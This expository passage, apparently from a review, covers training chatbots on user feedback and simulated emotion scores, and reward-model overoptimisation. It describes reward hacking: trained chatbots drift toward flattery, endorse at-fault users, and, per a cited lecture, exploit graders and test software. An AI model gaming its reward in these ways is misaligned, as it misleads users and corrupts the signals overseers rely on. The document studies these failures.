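This experiment optimised only weakly against the classifier. Every chosen reply was one of 20 that BlenderBot had written, which limits the divergence from the starting model to about 2. Reinforcement learning could find replies that BlenderBot would almost never write and that exploit the classifier's mistakes. Pang and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning, and they warn that it might need safeguards against reward gaming. Their results show how a mild preference for predicted joy changes a chatbot, but not how strong optimisation for it would.

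### Training on praise and complaints

Later work pays more attention to what users say about a reply. Liu and colleagues used two collections of logs: WildChat, from a free service where people did everyday tasks with GPT models, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, from a site where people mostly tested and compared chatbots. They had GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and label every user message after the first as praise, one of four kinds of complaint, or no feedback. Complaints here include rephrased requests and questions about missing details.

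GPT-4o-mini's labels were poor. On the 109 conversations the researchers labelled by hand, 61% of the messages it flagged as feedback were feedback, and it found only 36% of all the feedback. People did much better, with an agreement of 0.74 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) on whether a message was positive, negative or neither.

A classifier can label praise correctly even when the praise doesn't reflect the quality of the reply. Liu and colleagues found that many users of the LMSYS site praised a chatbot as a tactic to coax it into going further with a harmful request. The requests that led to praise were the worst written on LMSYS but the best written on WildChat. Praise is therefore better evidence of a good reply on WildChat than on LMSYS.

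In the first training experiment, Liu and colleagues used only whether the feedback was positive or negative. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, with KTO, a method that needs only a good or bad label for each reply, not pairs of replies to compare. KTO makes praised replies more probable and replies that drew complaints less probable.

A second experiment used the content of the complaints. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, wrote a new answer to each request, either from scratch or with access to the user's complaint, and the two small models learned to imitate these answers. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-turn problems, and on 500 longer requests from WildBench. The table gives the results for training on WildChat.

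| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Logged replies, labelled by users' reactions | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

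Training on the direction of feedback barely improved Vicuna. It improved Mistral, which started much lower, but training Mistral to imitate GPT-4o-mini's answers to random requests improved it far more. Training on feedback alone gave worse results with the LMSYS logs, where Vicuna's WildBench score fell to 21.3 and Mistral's hardly changed.

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint helped both models on short questions but hurt them on long requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that long requests usually state clearly what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess unstated wishes may follow those instructions less closely. For example, a model that has seen many users ask for more detail may write at length even when the request sets a limit.

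### Whether the graders missed the improvement

Don-Yehiya and colleagues dispute the conclusion that such feedback is too noisy to be useful, and blame the automated grading. Liu and colleagues had used a reward model to compare GPT-4o-mini's new answers to the LMSYS requests. The reward model scored the answer written with the complaint higher in only 19% of cases, and in 48% when it was also given the complaint.

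Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran a similar comparison on replies they had damaged themselves, so they knew what a good revision had to fix. Their larger model fixed the fault in 95.6% of cases with the complaint and 86.3% without it. But a stronger model, acting as judge, preferred the revision made without the complaint in 37.8% of cases and the one made with it in 27.2%. The rest were ties.

Some of those verdicts may be fair, because a revision made without the complaint can fix the fault and improve other things. But even when only the revision made with the complaint fixed the fault, the judge failed to choose it in 45% of cases. Revisions made with the complaint contained more changes to facts, completeness and logic, and fewer to tone and layout. The judge apparently detected changes to tone and layout more easily.

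This is a good reason to distrust the 19%, but it does not overturn the training results, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions rather than trained models. GPT-4 graded both of Liu and colleagues' benchmarks, and on MT-Bench three of the four models trained with complaints scored higher than the matching models trained without them. A general bias against such answers would not explain why they scored higher on one benchmark and lower on the other.

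### A reward model from 186,000 reactions

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion after training a reward model on users' reactions in a newer and larger version of WildChat.

Peng and colleagues first had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, sort 10,000 follow-up messages. It classified about 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. For the full dataset, the model used five levels: rejection, correction of an error, unclear, positive engagement, and clear satisfaction. After some repairs, the researchers dropped the unclear cases and kept 186,000 replies with labels from 1 (rejection) to 4 (satisfaction).

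These levels differ from sentiment scores. "I asked for Python, not C++" counts as a correction, although a sentiment classifier might well label it neutral. "Interesting, then what happens if we scale it?" counts as positive engagement because the user builds on the reply with approval.

The reward model learns from the order of the four levels. For each reply, it estimates three probabilities: that the label y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. If the true label is 3, training pushes the first two towards 1 and the last towards 0. The score for a reply is then

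R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give a score of 2.5. The method suits chat logs because it needs only one reply to each request, while most reward models learn from pairs of replies. It also does not assume that the step from rejection to correction is as large as the step from engagement to satisfaction.

Peng and colleagues compared their reward model with eight conventional ones. Their version with 8 billion parameters did best on a test of whether a reward model prefers a correct reply to a wrong one with a more attractive style (69.7%, against 62.8% for the best competitor). It scored lower than the best competitor on RewardBench, a widely used general test (86.0% against 95.1%), and slightly lower at predicting human preferences (62.5% against 64.6%). With the same number of examples, reward models trained on data from ten times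 as many users were consistently better.

They then used the reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B. Llama wrote eight replies to each of 20,000 prompts, and was trained with DPO to prefer the highest-scoring reply to the lowest-scoring one. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 for a conventional reward model used in the same way. The improvement extended beyond the two benchmarks graded by GPT-4o-mini. The score on school mathematics problems, which have definite answers, rose from 83.6% to 87.9%.

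### What the labels contain

Users often complain when a chatbot rightly declines a dangerous request, and a reward model trained on those complaints without correction learns to give refusals low scores. As one of their repairs, Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to find such cases and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the dataset. In a test, the smaller version of the reward model scored a proper refusal above a harmful answer in 90.4% of cases with this correction and in 28.5% without it.

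The correction made the reward model less accurate on harmless requests, where it should prefer the helpful answer. Its accuracy on these was 97.0% without the correction and 72.0% with it, apparently because it had gone from scoring refusals too low to scoring them too high. Such a large effect from so few labels is surprising, and repeated training runs would show how stable it is. But the result fits Liu and colleagues' observation that users praised improper answers. Both indicate that users' reactions are a poor guide where the developer wants the chatbot to refuse.

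As another repair, Peng and colleagues counted a neutral message as positive if it came within two turns of the user's positive reaction to a reply and was about much the same thing. This added 12,310 positive examples, an increase of 29%. In a check of 20 cases, the new label seemed right in 90%.

Those figures imply about 55,000 positive labels and 131,000 negative ones. If the full logs had the same mix as the sample of 10,000, 131,000 negative labels would come with fewer than 8,000 positive ones. The mined examples account for only a small part of the difference.

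The instructions to gpt-oss-120b probably explain much of the rest. When a user's message was unclear, they allowed the model to judge the chatbot's reply itself, marking a high-quality reply as positive engagement and a poor one as rejection. Many of the "user reactions" may therefore be gpt-oss-120b's own opinions, in which case not all of the reward model's success is evidence for the value of users' feedback. Peng and colleagues could separate the two influences by training another reward model only on grades that gpt-oss-120b gave without seeing the users' follow-up messages.

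Peng and colleagues also tested whether the reward model could distinguish well-received replies from badly received ones in new conversations, and it did so much better than conventional reward models. But they first removed complaints that they thought reflected personal taste. Removing them makes sense for a reward that applies to everyone, but the test then measures quality that most people would agree on more than it measures satisfaction, since a user who dislikes a long answer is dissatisfied even if most people would have liked it.

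*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) keeps this personal information by giving its reward model a description of the user, drawn from earlier conversations. The model then scores several candidate replies for that user. If someone has often preferred answers with statistics, replies with statistics get a higher score.

### Why the recent conclusions differ

The conclusions of Liu and colleagues and Peng and colleagues conflict less than they seem to, partly because the two teams made different comparisons. Liu and colleagues compared training on users' feedback with training on answers from GPT-4o-mini, a much stronger model than the ones they were training, and imitating a stronger model is hard to beat. Peng and colleagues tested only whether their reward model could improve Llama, and whether it did so better than another reward model.

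The teams also trained on different replies. KTO trained Vicuna and Mistral on logged replies from other chatbots, so it could not correct habits that those chatbots did not share. Peng and colleagues' reward model graded replies that Llama had just written. When they collected four replies per prompt before training and never refreshed them, Llama's average rose by 0.5 points, compared with 4.5 for fresh replies. Some of the disappointing results with logged feedback may therefore come from the training method rather than the users.

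Finally, Peng and colleagues took more care with their labels, leaving out unclear messages and correcting a known error. Liu and colleagues' classifier, by contrast, missed most of the feedback. The cleaner labels probably helped, although the judgements of gpt-oss-120b may have too.

Both teams measured success with benchmarks and automated graders. Jaques and colleagues had people talk to the trained chatbots, which is the only reason they could see that warmer reactions went with lower ratings. Llama could have a similar gap despite its higher scores, because nobody asked users whether they were more satisfied with its new replies.

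## Training on the emotion scores of simulated users

A developer can have a second language model play the user and score how that user feels after each reply, instead of predicting real users' reactions. A language model can react to any reply, whereas Shi and Yu's simulated caller relied on recorded calls. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a small chatbot on these scores alone.

### How the simulated user works

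RLVER takes its simulated users from SAGE, a system that Zhang, Ma and colleagues built to test chatbots (*Sentient Agent as a Judge*, 2025). Before each conversation, a language model invents a character with a name, age, job, hobbies and way of speaking. It then writes a background story about a problem in the character's life and a hidden intention, which the character must not reveal outright. The story also describes which replies would raise or lower the character's emotion.

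RLVER uses 500 simulated users for training and 100 for testing. Each has one of eight hidden intentions, which are about equally common. In the training set, 250 users want emotional support: a patient listener, deep empathy, praise for something they did, or agreement that they were not at fault. The other 250 want advice, a critical analysis of the problem, an explanation of other people's behaviour, or help reflecting on their own behaviour.

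After each reply, the model playing the user answers a fixed series of questions. It states what the chatbot was trying to say, whether this serves the hidden intention, what the user is thinking and how the user feels about the reply. It ends with a number from −10 to 10, which the program adds to an emotion score between 0 and 100. A second prompt then has the model write the user's next message to match the new score. Users below 10 say goodbye and leave, and users who reach 100 thank the chatbot and leave. The reward for the whole conversation is

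reward = final emotion score / 100

The prompt defines emotion as how much the character enjoys and engages with the conversation. The model must also take the hidden intention into account, so the score mixes mood with satisfaction.

### Two examples

Zhang, Ma and colleagues give an example in which a simulated user with an emotion score of 40 wrote that they had been going to many events but felt that something was missing. GPT-4o wrote a sympathetic reply suggesting that the user might be looking for a deeper connection, and the score rose to 50. OpenAI's o3 listed four possible gaps in the user's life with exercises for filling them, and the score rose to 45. DeepSeek-R1 claimed to know the feeling and recommended paying attention to exciting moments, and the score fell from 40 to 35. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that as an AI it did not attend events, and compared the feeling to a missing link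 in its knowledge. The score fell from 40 to 30, and the user answered that the analogy sounded impressive but that they needed more.

Wang and colleagues publish a longer conversation with their trained chatbot, but without the emotion scores. The scores below, which start from 40, are invented to show how the rules work. The user's hidden intention is to get sincere praise and determined support.

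The user says that their boss and colleagues did not like an idea they proposed at a meeting. The chatbot sympathises and promises to listen (+5, to 45). The user adds that the boss cut them off and said the idea lacked depth. The chatbot answers that they deserve to be heard and that ideas based on solid expertise deserve a fair chance (+8, to 53). When the user asks what to do next, the chatbot suggests talking to the boss privately or trying again at a later meeting. The user is grateful but still lacks confidence (+2, to 55). The chatbot then praises the user's courage and honesty and calls their behaviour leadership (+10, to 65). If the conversation ended there, the reward would be 0.65. A user who starts at 40 needs at least six replies to reach 100, even if each earns the maximum.

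The chatbot never asks what the idea was or whether the boss had a point. It has no evidence of expertise or leadership, but the hidden intention calls for praise, so a high score would be correct under the simulator's rules. Another trained version, whose instructions said it was chatting with a friend, offered to get something to eat with the user later, which a chatbot cannot do.

### Training and results

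Wang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and compared two reinforcement learning algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) compares rewards with an estimate of the expected reward, as HappyBot's training did, but also limits the size of each update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses a group average instead of the estimate. Here, the chatbot had four conversations with the same user, and training reinforced those that scored above the average of the four. Some versions of the chatbot also had to write down their thoughts before each reply.

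| Version | Emotional support | Chit-chat | Mathematics | Coding | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 37.8 | 77.8 | 26.7 | 70.4 |
| PPO | 61.7 | 53.4 | 76.2 | 33.3 | 72.3 |
| PPO with thinking | 79.2 | 62.1 | 76.6 | 28.0 | 68.6 |
| GRPO | 68.3 | 49.2 | 77.4 | 30.0 | 72.1 |
| GRPO with thinking | 72.0 | 53.0 | 75.2 | 29.3 | 69.7 |

The first two columns show average final emotion scores. With the best version, 42% of the emotional-support conversations reached 100, up from 2%, and the share that ended below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. General abilities changed little. The mathematics score, for example, fell from 77.8 to 76.6, a difference of six problems out of 500.

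This small model scored 79.2, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82.4. But DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing, and the test users had the same eight hidden intentions as the training users. In chit-chat, where the intentions were different, the trained model scored 62.1 and Gemini 83.3. Some of what the model learned carried over to other conversations, but much of the gain seems specific to the users it trained with.

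### Whether the reward is verifiable

Researchers usually call a reward verifiable when a program can check it, for example by comparing an answer with the correct one or by running code. Wang and colleagues call their emotion score verifiable because every change in it follows from explicit steps and comes with an explanation. But a language model carries out those steps, and there is no correct score to check its result against.

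The emotion scores depend considerably on which model plays the user. Zhang, Ma and colleagues had four models play the users in conversations with the same ten chatbots. The average final score was 46.5 with DeepSeek-V3, 58.3 and 63.9 with two versions of Gemini 2.5, and 64.8 with GPT-4o. The four models ranked the chatbots similarly, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. But GPT-4o rewarded superficial reassurance such as "Everything will be fine!", while DeepSeek-V3 gave generic comfort lower scores. A chatbot trained with GPT-4o as the user could learn to use such phrases constantly, so similar rankings of existing chatbots are weak evidence that a reward is safe to train on.

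Wang and colleagues argue that their reward resists hacking because the simulated users want different things. They also show that the chatbot did not raise its scores simply by writing more, but there are other ways to exploit the score. During training, praise and deep empathy became much more common, while problem analysis and tailored advice stayed rare, even though half of the users were seeking analysis, advice or reflection. Wang and colleagues see this as a shift from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, but it may have a less flattering explanation. They note that the standard user may react well to general encouragement even when it does not serve the user's goal, so encouragement could be an easy way to please almost everyone.

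They also built more demanding users, who reveal less about themselves and react well only to replies that address their goal. Given the same replies, these users reacted positively to 33.1%, compared with 52.4% for the standard users.

| Users in training | Thinking | Score with standard users | Score with demanding users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | no | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Standard | yes | 79.2 | 59.6 |
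| Demanding | no | 19.8 | 25.9 |
| Demanding | yes | 66.4 | 44.7 |

Chatbots trained with the standard users did better even when tested with the demanding ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that a weak chatbot rarely pleases a demanding user and so gets too little feedback to learn from. The demanding users were both stricter and more reserved, so the experiment can't show which trait made learning harder. Scores also depended heavily on which users gave them, with the best chatbot scoring almost 20 points lower with the demanding users.

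Later systems try to define the score more tightly. *EIBench* (2026) gives each simulated user separate scores for anger and trust. The model playing the user must change a score by 1 or 2 points for a generic acknowledgement, by 3 to 5 for a reply that addresses the real concern, and by 6 to 8 only rarely. Its prompt includes a warning that a single nice line should not have a large effect. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, object to fixed criteria because a person's needs change during a conversation. They train a model, partly on human preferences, to write new scoring criteria as the conversation develops. Both designs make it harder to raise the score with empty encouragement, but a language model still judges which replies are empty.

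### Users who want to hear that they did nothing wrong

A simulated user can also follow its instructions perfectly and still teach the chatbot something harmful. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* by changing the share of RLVER's users who seek validation. They report an original share of 24.6%, which matches the 66 training users who want to hear that they were not at fault plus the 57 who want praise. They trained the same small Qwen model with shares of 0%, 12%, 24.6% and 50%, using a newer model to play the users.

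They then gave the chatbots 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Before training, the chatbot told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault of theirs. After training without validation-seekers, the figure was still 34% to 36%. Each ten-point increase in the percentage of validation-seekers raised it by three to four points.

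To find out whether the chatbot had become worse at recognising fault, the researchers used two measures from signal-detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of blameless posters the chatbot endorses, F is the share of at-fault posters it endorses, and z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A higher d′ means the chatbot distinguishes the two groups better, and a lower c means it endorses people more readily. Before training, H was 61% and F was 34%, so d′ was about 0.69 and c about 0.07. Raising the share of validation-seekers from 0% to 50% made the chatbot endorse more people in both groups without making it worse at telling the two groups apart. c fell by 0.46 and d′ rose by 0.12, which corresponds to endorsing roughly 79% of blameless posters and 50% of at-fault ones.

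This happened because the chatbot had no access to the users' hidden intentions, and their opening messages gave little indication of them. It could not limit its approval to the users who wanted it, so training made it more approving of everyone. When at-fault posters asked the chatbot to tell them directly if they were wrong, endorsement still rose by 11 points, only slightly less than the 13-point rise when they made no request.

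Replacing the emotion score did not remove the problem. In one test, the reward was a language model's rating of the whole conversation from 1 to 10, made without access to the hidden intention or the emotion score. Raising the share of validation-seekers among the simulated users from zero to 50% increased endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty by 13 points with this reward, compared with 17 with the emotion score. The rated conversations still included users' happy reactions to approval, so a developer who has a model grade real conversations might face the same problem.

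Standard tests of empathy and of sycophancy (telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests) did not detect the change. Zhang, Xie and colleagues also examined six published chatbots trained for empathy. Five were more likely than their starting models to endorse at-fault posters who asked for honesty. For RLVER's GRPO version, the increase was only 3 to 6 points, depending on which model labelled the replies. For *Kardia-R1* (2025), whose reward came from a written rubric covering emotional grounding, reasoning about context and consistency with the user's personality, endorsement rose from 30% to 64%. These chatbots differ from their starting models in more than the reward, so the controlled experiment is better evidence of the cause, although its results varied widely between repeated runs. Two runs with RLVER's original mix raised this endorsement rate by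 6 and 13 points.

### Emotion in booking systems

In emotional support, hardly anything outside the user's reaction shows whether the chatbot did well. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, used simulated emotion in a setting with a separate measure of success. Their system, LUSTER, helps users find and book places that meet certain requirements. It writes several replies to the same message, and a simulated user reacts to each with an emotion that counts as +1, 0 or −1. The emotion reward is

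reward = (s − mean) / σ

Here s is the value of the reaction, and the mean and standard deviation σ are calculated over the reactions to all the candidate replies. If three of four replies get a neutral reaction and one gets a positive reaction, the positive one receives a reward of 1.73 and each neutral one −0.58. An adequate reply can therefore get a negative reward because another reply drew a better reaction. A second reward, for completing the task, depends on the whole conversation.

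Feng and colleagues tested the rewards separately and together on two small models, with 3,000 simulated conversations for each version. Sentiment in the table is the average of the users' reactions.

| Training | Llama: tasks completed | Llama: sentiment | Phi: tasks completed | Phi: sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation with emotion labels | 54.7% | 0.342 | 47.5% | 0.310 |
| Plus emotion reward | 49.0% | 0.404 | 49.8% | 0.345 |
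| Plus success reward | 56.9% | 0.339 | 50.8% | 0.324 |
| Plus both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 | 51.2% | 0.316 |

With Llama, the emotion reward alone made the simulated users happier but reduced the share of completed tasks by almost six points. Missing or invented details in the replies also became more common. This fits *GAUGE*'s finding that a simulated customer can be satisfied even when the task has failed. With Phi, the emotion reward alone raised task completion slightly, so it does not always reduce completion. Adding the emotion reward to the success reward raised completion by 1.1 points with Llama and 0.4 with Phi, but differences that small could easily be due to chance.

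### Whether people would feel the same

For SAGE, Zhang, Ma and colleagues gave four people 100 conversation excerpts and the same information about the user that the model had, then asked whether the user's emotion should rise or fall. The people agreed with the model 85.3% of the time on average, and with one another 78.5% of the time. This suggests that the model is good at predicting how readers think a described character would react. But the readers weren't reporting their own feelings, and they judged only the direction of the change, while the reward also depends on its size.

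The SAGE paper also reports a correlation of 0.82 between emotion scores and scores on a psychological questionnaire about how well a person feels understood. DeepSeek-V3, not a person, filled in the questionnaire, using the thoughts it had written for the simulated users, so the result mainly shows that the model is consistent with itself. The July 2025 version of RLVER reports no test with people. *PERM* (2026) uses a reward that combines estimates of how well the chatbot empathises, how the person seeking support would receive the reply, and how the conversation looks to a bystander. In a blinded study, users preferred the resulting chatbot 70% of the time, although a preference for a reply does not show that it made anyone feel better.

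Feng and colleagues paid workers to use three booking systems (LUSTER, EmoLoop and LUSTER-base) and then rate their own feelings from 1 to 5. EmoLoop is an older system made of separate modules and was also trained with an emotion reward. LUSTER-base is LUSTER without emotion labels or reinforcement learning.

| System | Simulated sentiment | Simulated tasks completed | People's own sentiment | People who thought the task succeeded |
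|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmoLoop | 0.380 | 37.2% | 3.86 | 82.6% |
| LUSTER-base | 0.327 | 54.4% | 4.05 | 87.8% |
| LUSTER | 0.352 | 58.0% | 4.22 | 90.9% |

The simulated users were happiest with EmoLoop, the system that people liked least, so a developer choosing among the three systems by simulated emotion would have picked it. People's ratings followed the order of simulated task completion instead. Three systems are too few to establish a pattern, and the simulated score averages reactions over the whole conversation, while people gave one rating at the end.

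The trial is weaker evidence that the emotion reward helped. Feng and colleagues report that people felt significantly better after using LUSTER than after EmoLoop, but found no significant difference between LUSTER and LUSTER-base. Even if there were one, the success reward or the emotion labels could have caused it. The workers also wrote much shorter messages than the simulated users, who spelled out their requests more fully, so the system was trained on a kind of user that seldom appeared in the trial.

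## What happens when a model is optimised too hard against the score

OpenAI researchers once trained a language model too far on a reward for positive sentiment, and it began to end every story at a wedding party. The transition to the wedding usually made sense, but at least once the model inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding. This account is an anecdote from an internet forum comment that includes no data, but the mechanism is easy to reconstruct.

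A classifier's confidence that a text is positive is different from how happy the events in it are. A story about a patient who recovers has to mention the illness, so a weak classifier might score it 0.95. A story about a wedding party includes little that is negative and might score 0.99. Suppose the starting model ends 10% of its stories with recoveries and similar good news, 0.1% with weddings, and the rest with events that score much lower. If the KL penalty has a coefficient β of 0.005, the optimal policy ends about 97% of its stories with weddings. The classifier scores each story separately, so only the KL penalty discourages the model from writing the same ending every time.

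The OpenAI classifier scored the model's own stories rather than users' messages. But a model can exploit a predictor of users' reactions in the same way, because that predictor also scores the model's text.

### Three replies to one request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to check a business plan, and the chatbot can give three replies: one blunt and right, one kind and right, and one flattering and wrong. The starting model gives them with probabilities of 0.68, 0.30 and 0.02. A reward model predicts that the user's next message will have a sentiment of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9 respectively, while the true value of the replies to the user is 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. These numbers are invented, but the formula π₀ · exp(r/β) gives the rest of the table.

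| β | Blunt, right | Kind, right | Flattering, wrong | Average score | Average true value | KL | Correlation of score and true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 68% | 30% | 2% | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 43% | 52% | 5% | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 14% | 73% | 13% | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.68 | −0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0% | 22% | 78% | 0.86 | 0.27 | 2.81 | −1.00 |

At first, training mostly replaces blunt replies with kind ones, which score 0.5 higher and are in fact better. Flattering replies score only 0.2 higher than kind ones and start out fifteen times rarer, so a mild reward hardly changes the balance between the two. But the ratio of flattering to kind replies grows by a factor of exp(0.2/β), which is 2.7 when β is 0.2 and 55 when β is 0.05. By then the blunt replies have gone, and the score can rise further only if flattery replaces good answers.

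The turning point follows from a simple rule:

change in average true value per unit of 1/β = Cov(score, true value)

The covariance is taken over the replies the model writes at that stage of training. True value rises while higher-scoring replies tend to be better, and falls once they tend to be worse. Here it peaks at a β of almost exactly 0.2 and is below the starting model's value when β is less than about 0.09. A developer who checked the score on old logs would find a correlation of 0.76, higher than the 0.65 that GPT-4.1 reached with support customers, and would get no warning of this decline.

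Best-of-n sampling has the same problem. With the same three possible replies, keeping the highest-scoring of 4 samples raises the average true value to 0.75. Keeping the highest-scoring of 20 lowers it to 0.63, and of 100 to 0.21, because a larger set of samples is more likely to include the flattering reply.

Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting in a lecture, *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does worse on new ones, so testing it on new examples reveals the problem. An overoptimised model has become better at earning the proxy reward, even on new prompts, so the fault can be detected only by measuring something other than the proxy. Lambert lists stock phrases, hedging, excessive apologies and endless repetition of a single word among the symptoms in early chat models.

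### Four variants of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted the ways a proxy can diverge from a goal into four variants of Goodhart's law. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises these variants, all of which can affect a sentiment score.

Regressional Goodhart results from an imperfect correlation between proxy and goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates are probably better than average, but a team that also tested their skill would do better. In the same way, the replies that draw the warmest messages include some that reached users who were already in a good mood. If the score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, then

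expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

Each extra point of score raises quality, on average, by the square of the correlation between score and quality. That is 0.04 points when the correlation is 0.2 and 0.42 points when it is 0.65. Noise of this kind wastes most of the optimisation, but a higher score still predicts higher quality.

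In extremal Goodhart, optimisation produces cases outside the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. In ordinary logs, replies with a friendly sentence may well be better than replies without one. A reward model that has learned this may give its highest score to a reply made up only of friendly sentences, which never appears in the logs. The wedding parties are probably an example, and so is the flattering reply, which was too rare at the start to affect the correlation much.

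Causal Goodhart occurs when something else causes both the proxy and the goal, so that raising the proxy directly does nothing for the goal. Users often say thanks and goodbye when a task has gone well. A chatbot that says goodbye first may get a warm farewell in return, but this does not complete the task. Similarly, Meta's chatbot began to say "bye" more often when it was rewarded for predicted hearts.

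In adversarial Goodhart, somebody games the proxy on purpose. A shop could use fake accounts to thank a chatbot whenever it recommended the shop's products, and a developer who trained on those logs would be training the chatbot to advertise the shop. A capable model might also work out how its replies are scored and write for the classifier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) suggests that its models were too weak to do this. Lambert's lecture describes more recent models that exploit graders and test software instead of solving the task, so developers can no longer rely on models being too weak.

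### How quality rises and then falls

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI were the first to measure overoptimisation of reward models in detail. Having people judge thousands of training stages would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 comparisons between replies with this "gold" model, then used the labels to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimised a GPT-3 model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

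The proxy scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose, peaked and fell. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The starting model scores zero, a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain is gone by d = a/b, where the KL is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain is gone once the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with n up to 1,000, and it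 correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance, which is discouraging for developers who have only a few hundred labelled reactions. A larger language model gained less from the training but did not overoptimise more. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at nearly the same KL.

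Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between the proxy's initial rise and the coefficient *a* mainly to regressional Goodhart, and the coefficient *b* mainly to extremal Goodhart. If a developer covers the same distance *d* in *k* stages and trains a new reward model on fresh labels at each stage, the paper's formula predicts an extra gain of *b* · *d* · log *k*. This gain is a calculation, not an experimental result, and the retraining leaves the regressional part unchanged.

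The models in this study are now old, and the values of a and b apply only to that setting. The gold model also defined what counted as good, so the curves show only the damage from imitating it imperfectly. They don't measure any gap between users' sentiment and their satisfaction.

### When a KL penalty fails

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty acted only like stopping the training early. At any given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

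Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty can fail completely if the reward has rare, enormous errors. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X the error. An error is heavy-tailed if, for every t above zero,

e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

This means the probability of very large errors shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. A model can then earn a huge average reward by very rarely giving a reply with an enormous scoring error and otherwise behaving like the starting model.

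Suppose rewards are heavy-tailed, with a 1/x² chance that a reply's reward exceeds x. Raising the chance of a reward above 100 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 adds more than a point to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of 0.036 from the original model. Raising the chance of a reward above 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 adds about as much to the average, but the divergence is only 0.0008. Higher thresholds can make the divergence arbitrarily small for a similar gain, so even with a KL penalty the average reward can grow without limit while the true value stays where it was before training. If the tail is light, with a chance of e⁻ˣ instead, reaching the same two rates produces divergences of 0.94 and 1.00, so the penalty works.

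*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without a KL penalty. The proxy loses only some of its usefulness when its error follows a bell curve. But if the error has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest proxy values, so choosing the top scorers does harm.

Kwa and colleagues also checked whether rewards from real reward models are heavy-tailed. They sampled 16,000 replies from a Llama chat model and scored them with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed. They then searched for strings of tokens with unusually high rewards. The highest-scoring string got 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only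 about 0.02. The two reward models they tested therefore seem safe from this failure.

Most sentiment scores also avoid this catastrophe because they have a maximum. A probability cannot exceed 1, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe. But optimising a bounded reward can still go badly wrong. The three replies all score below 1, yet true value fell to 0.27 at a KL of 2.81. The reassuring theorem for light tails assumes that the error is independent of the true value. That assumption fails here, because the worst reply has an error of 0.8, while the other two have errors of −0.3 and −0.2. Flattery likewise produces a large positive error in a sentiment score. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models probably violate the independence assumption, and for sentiment this is the more serious weakness.

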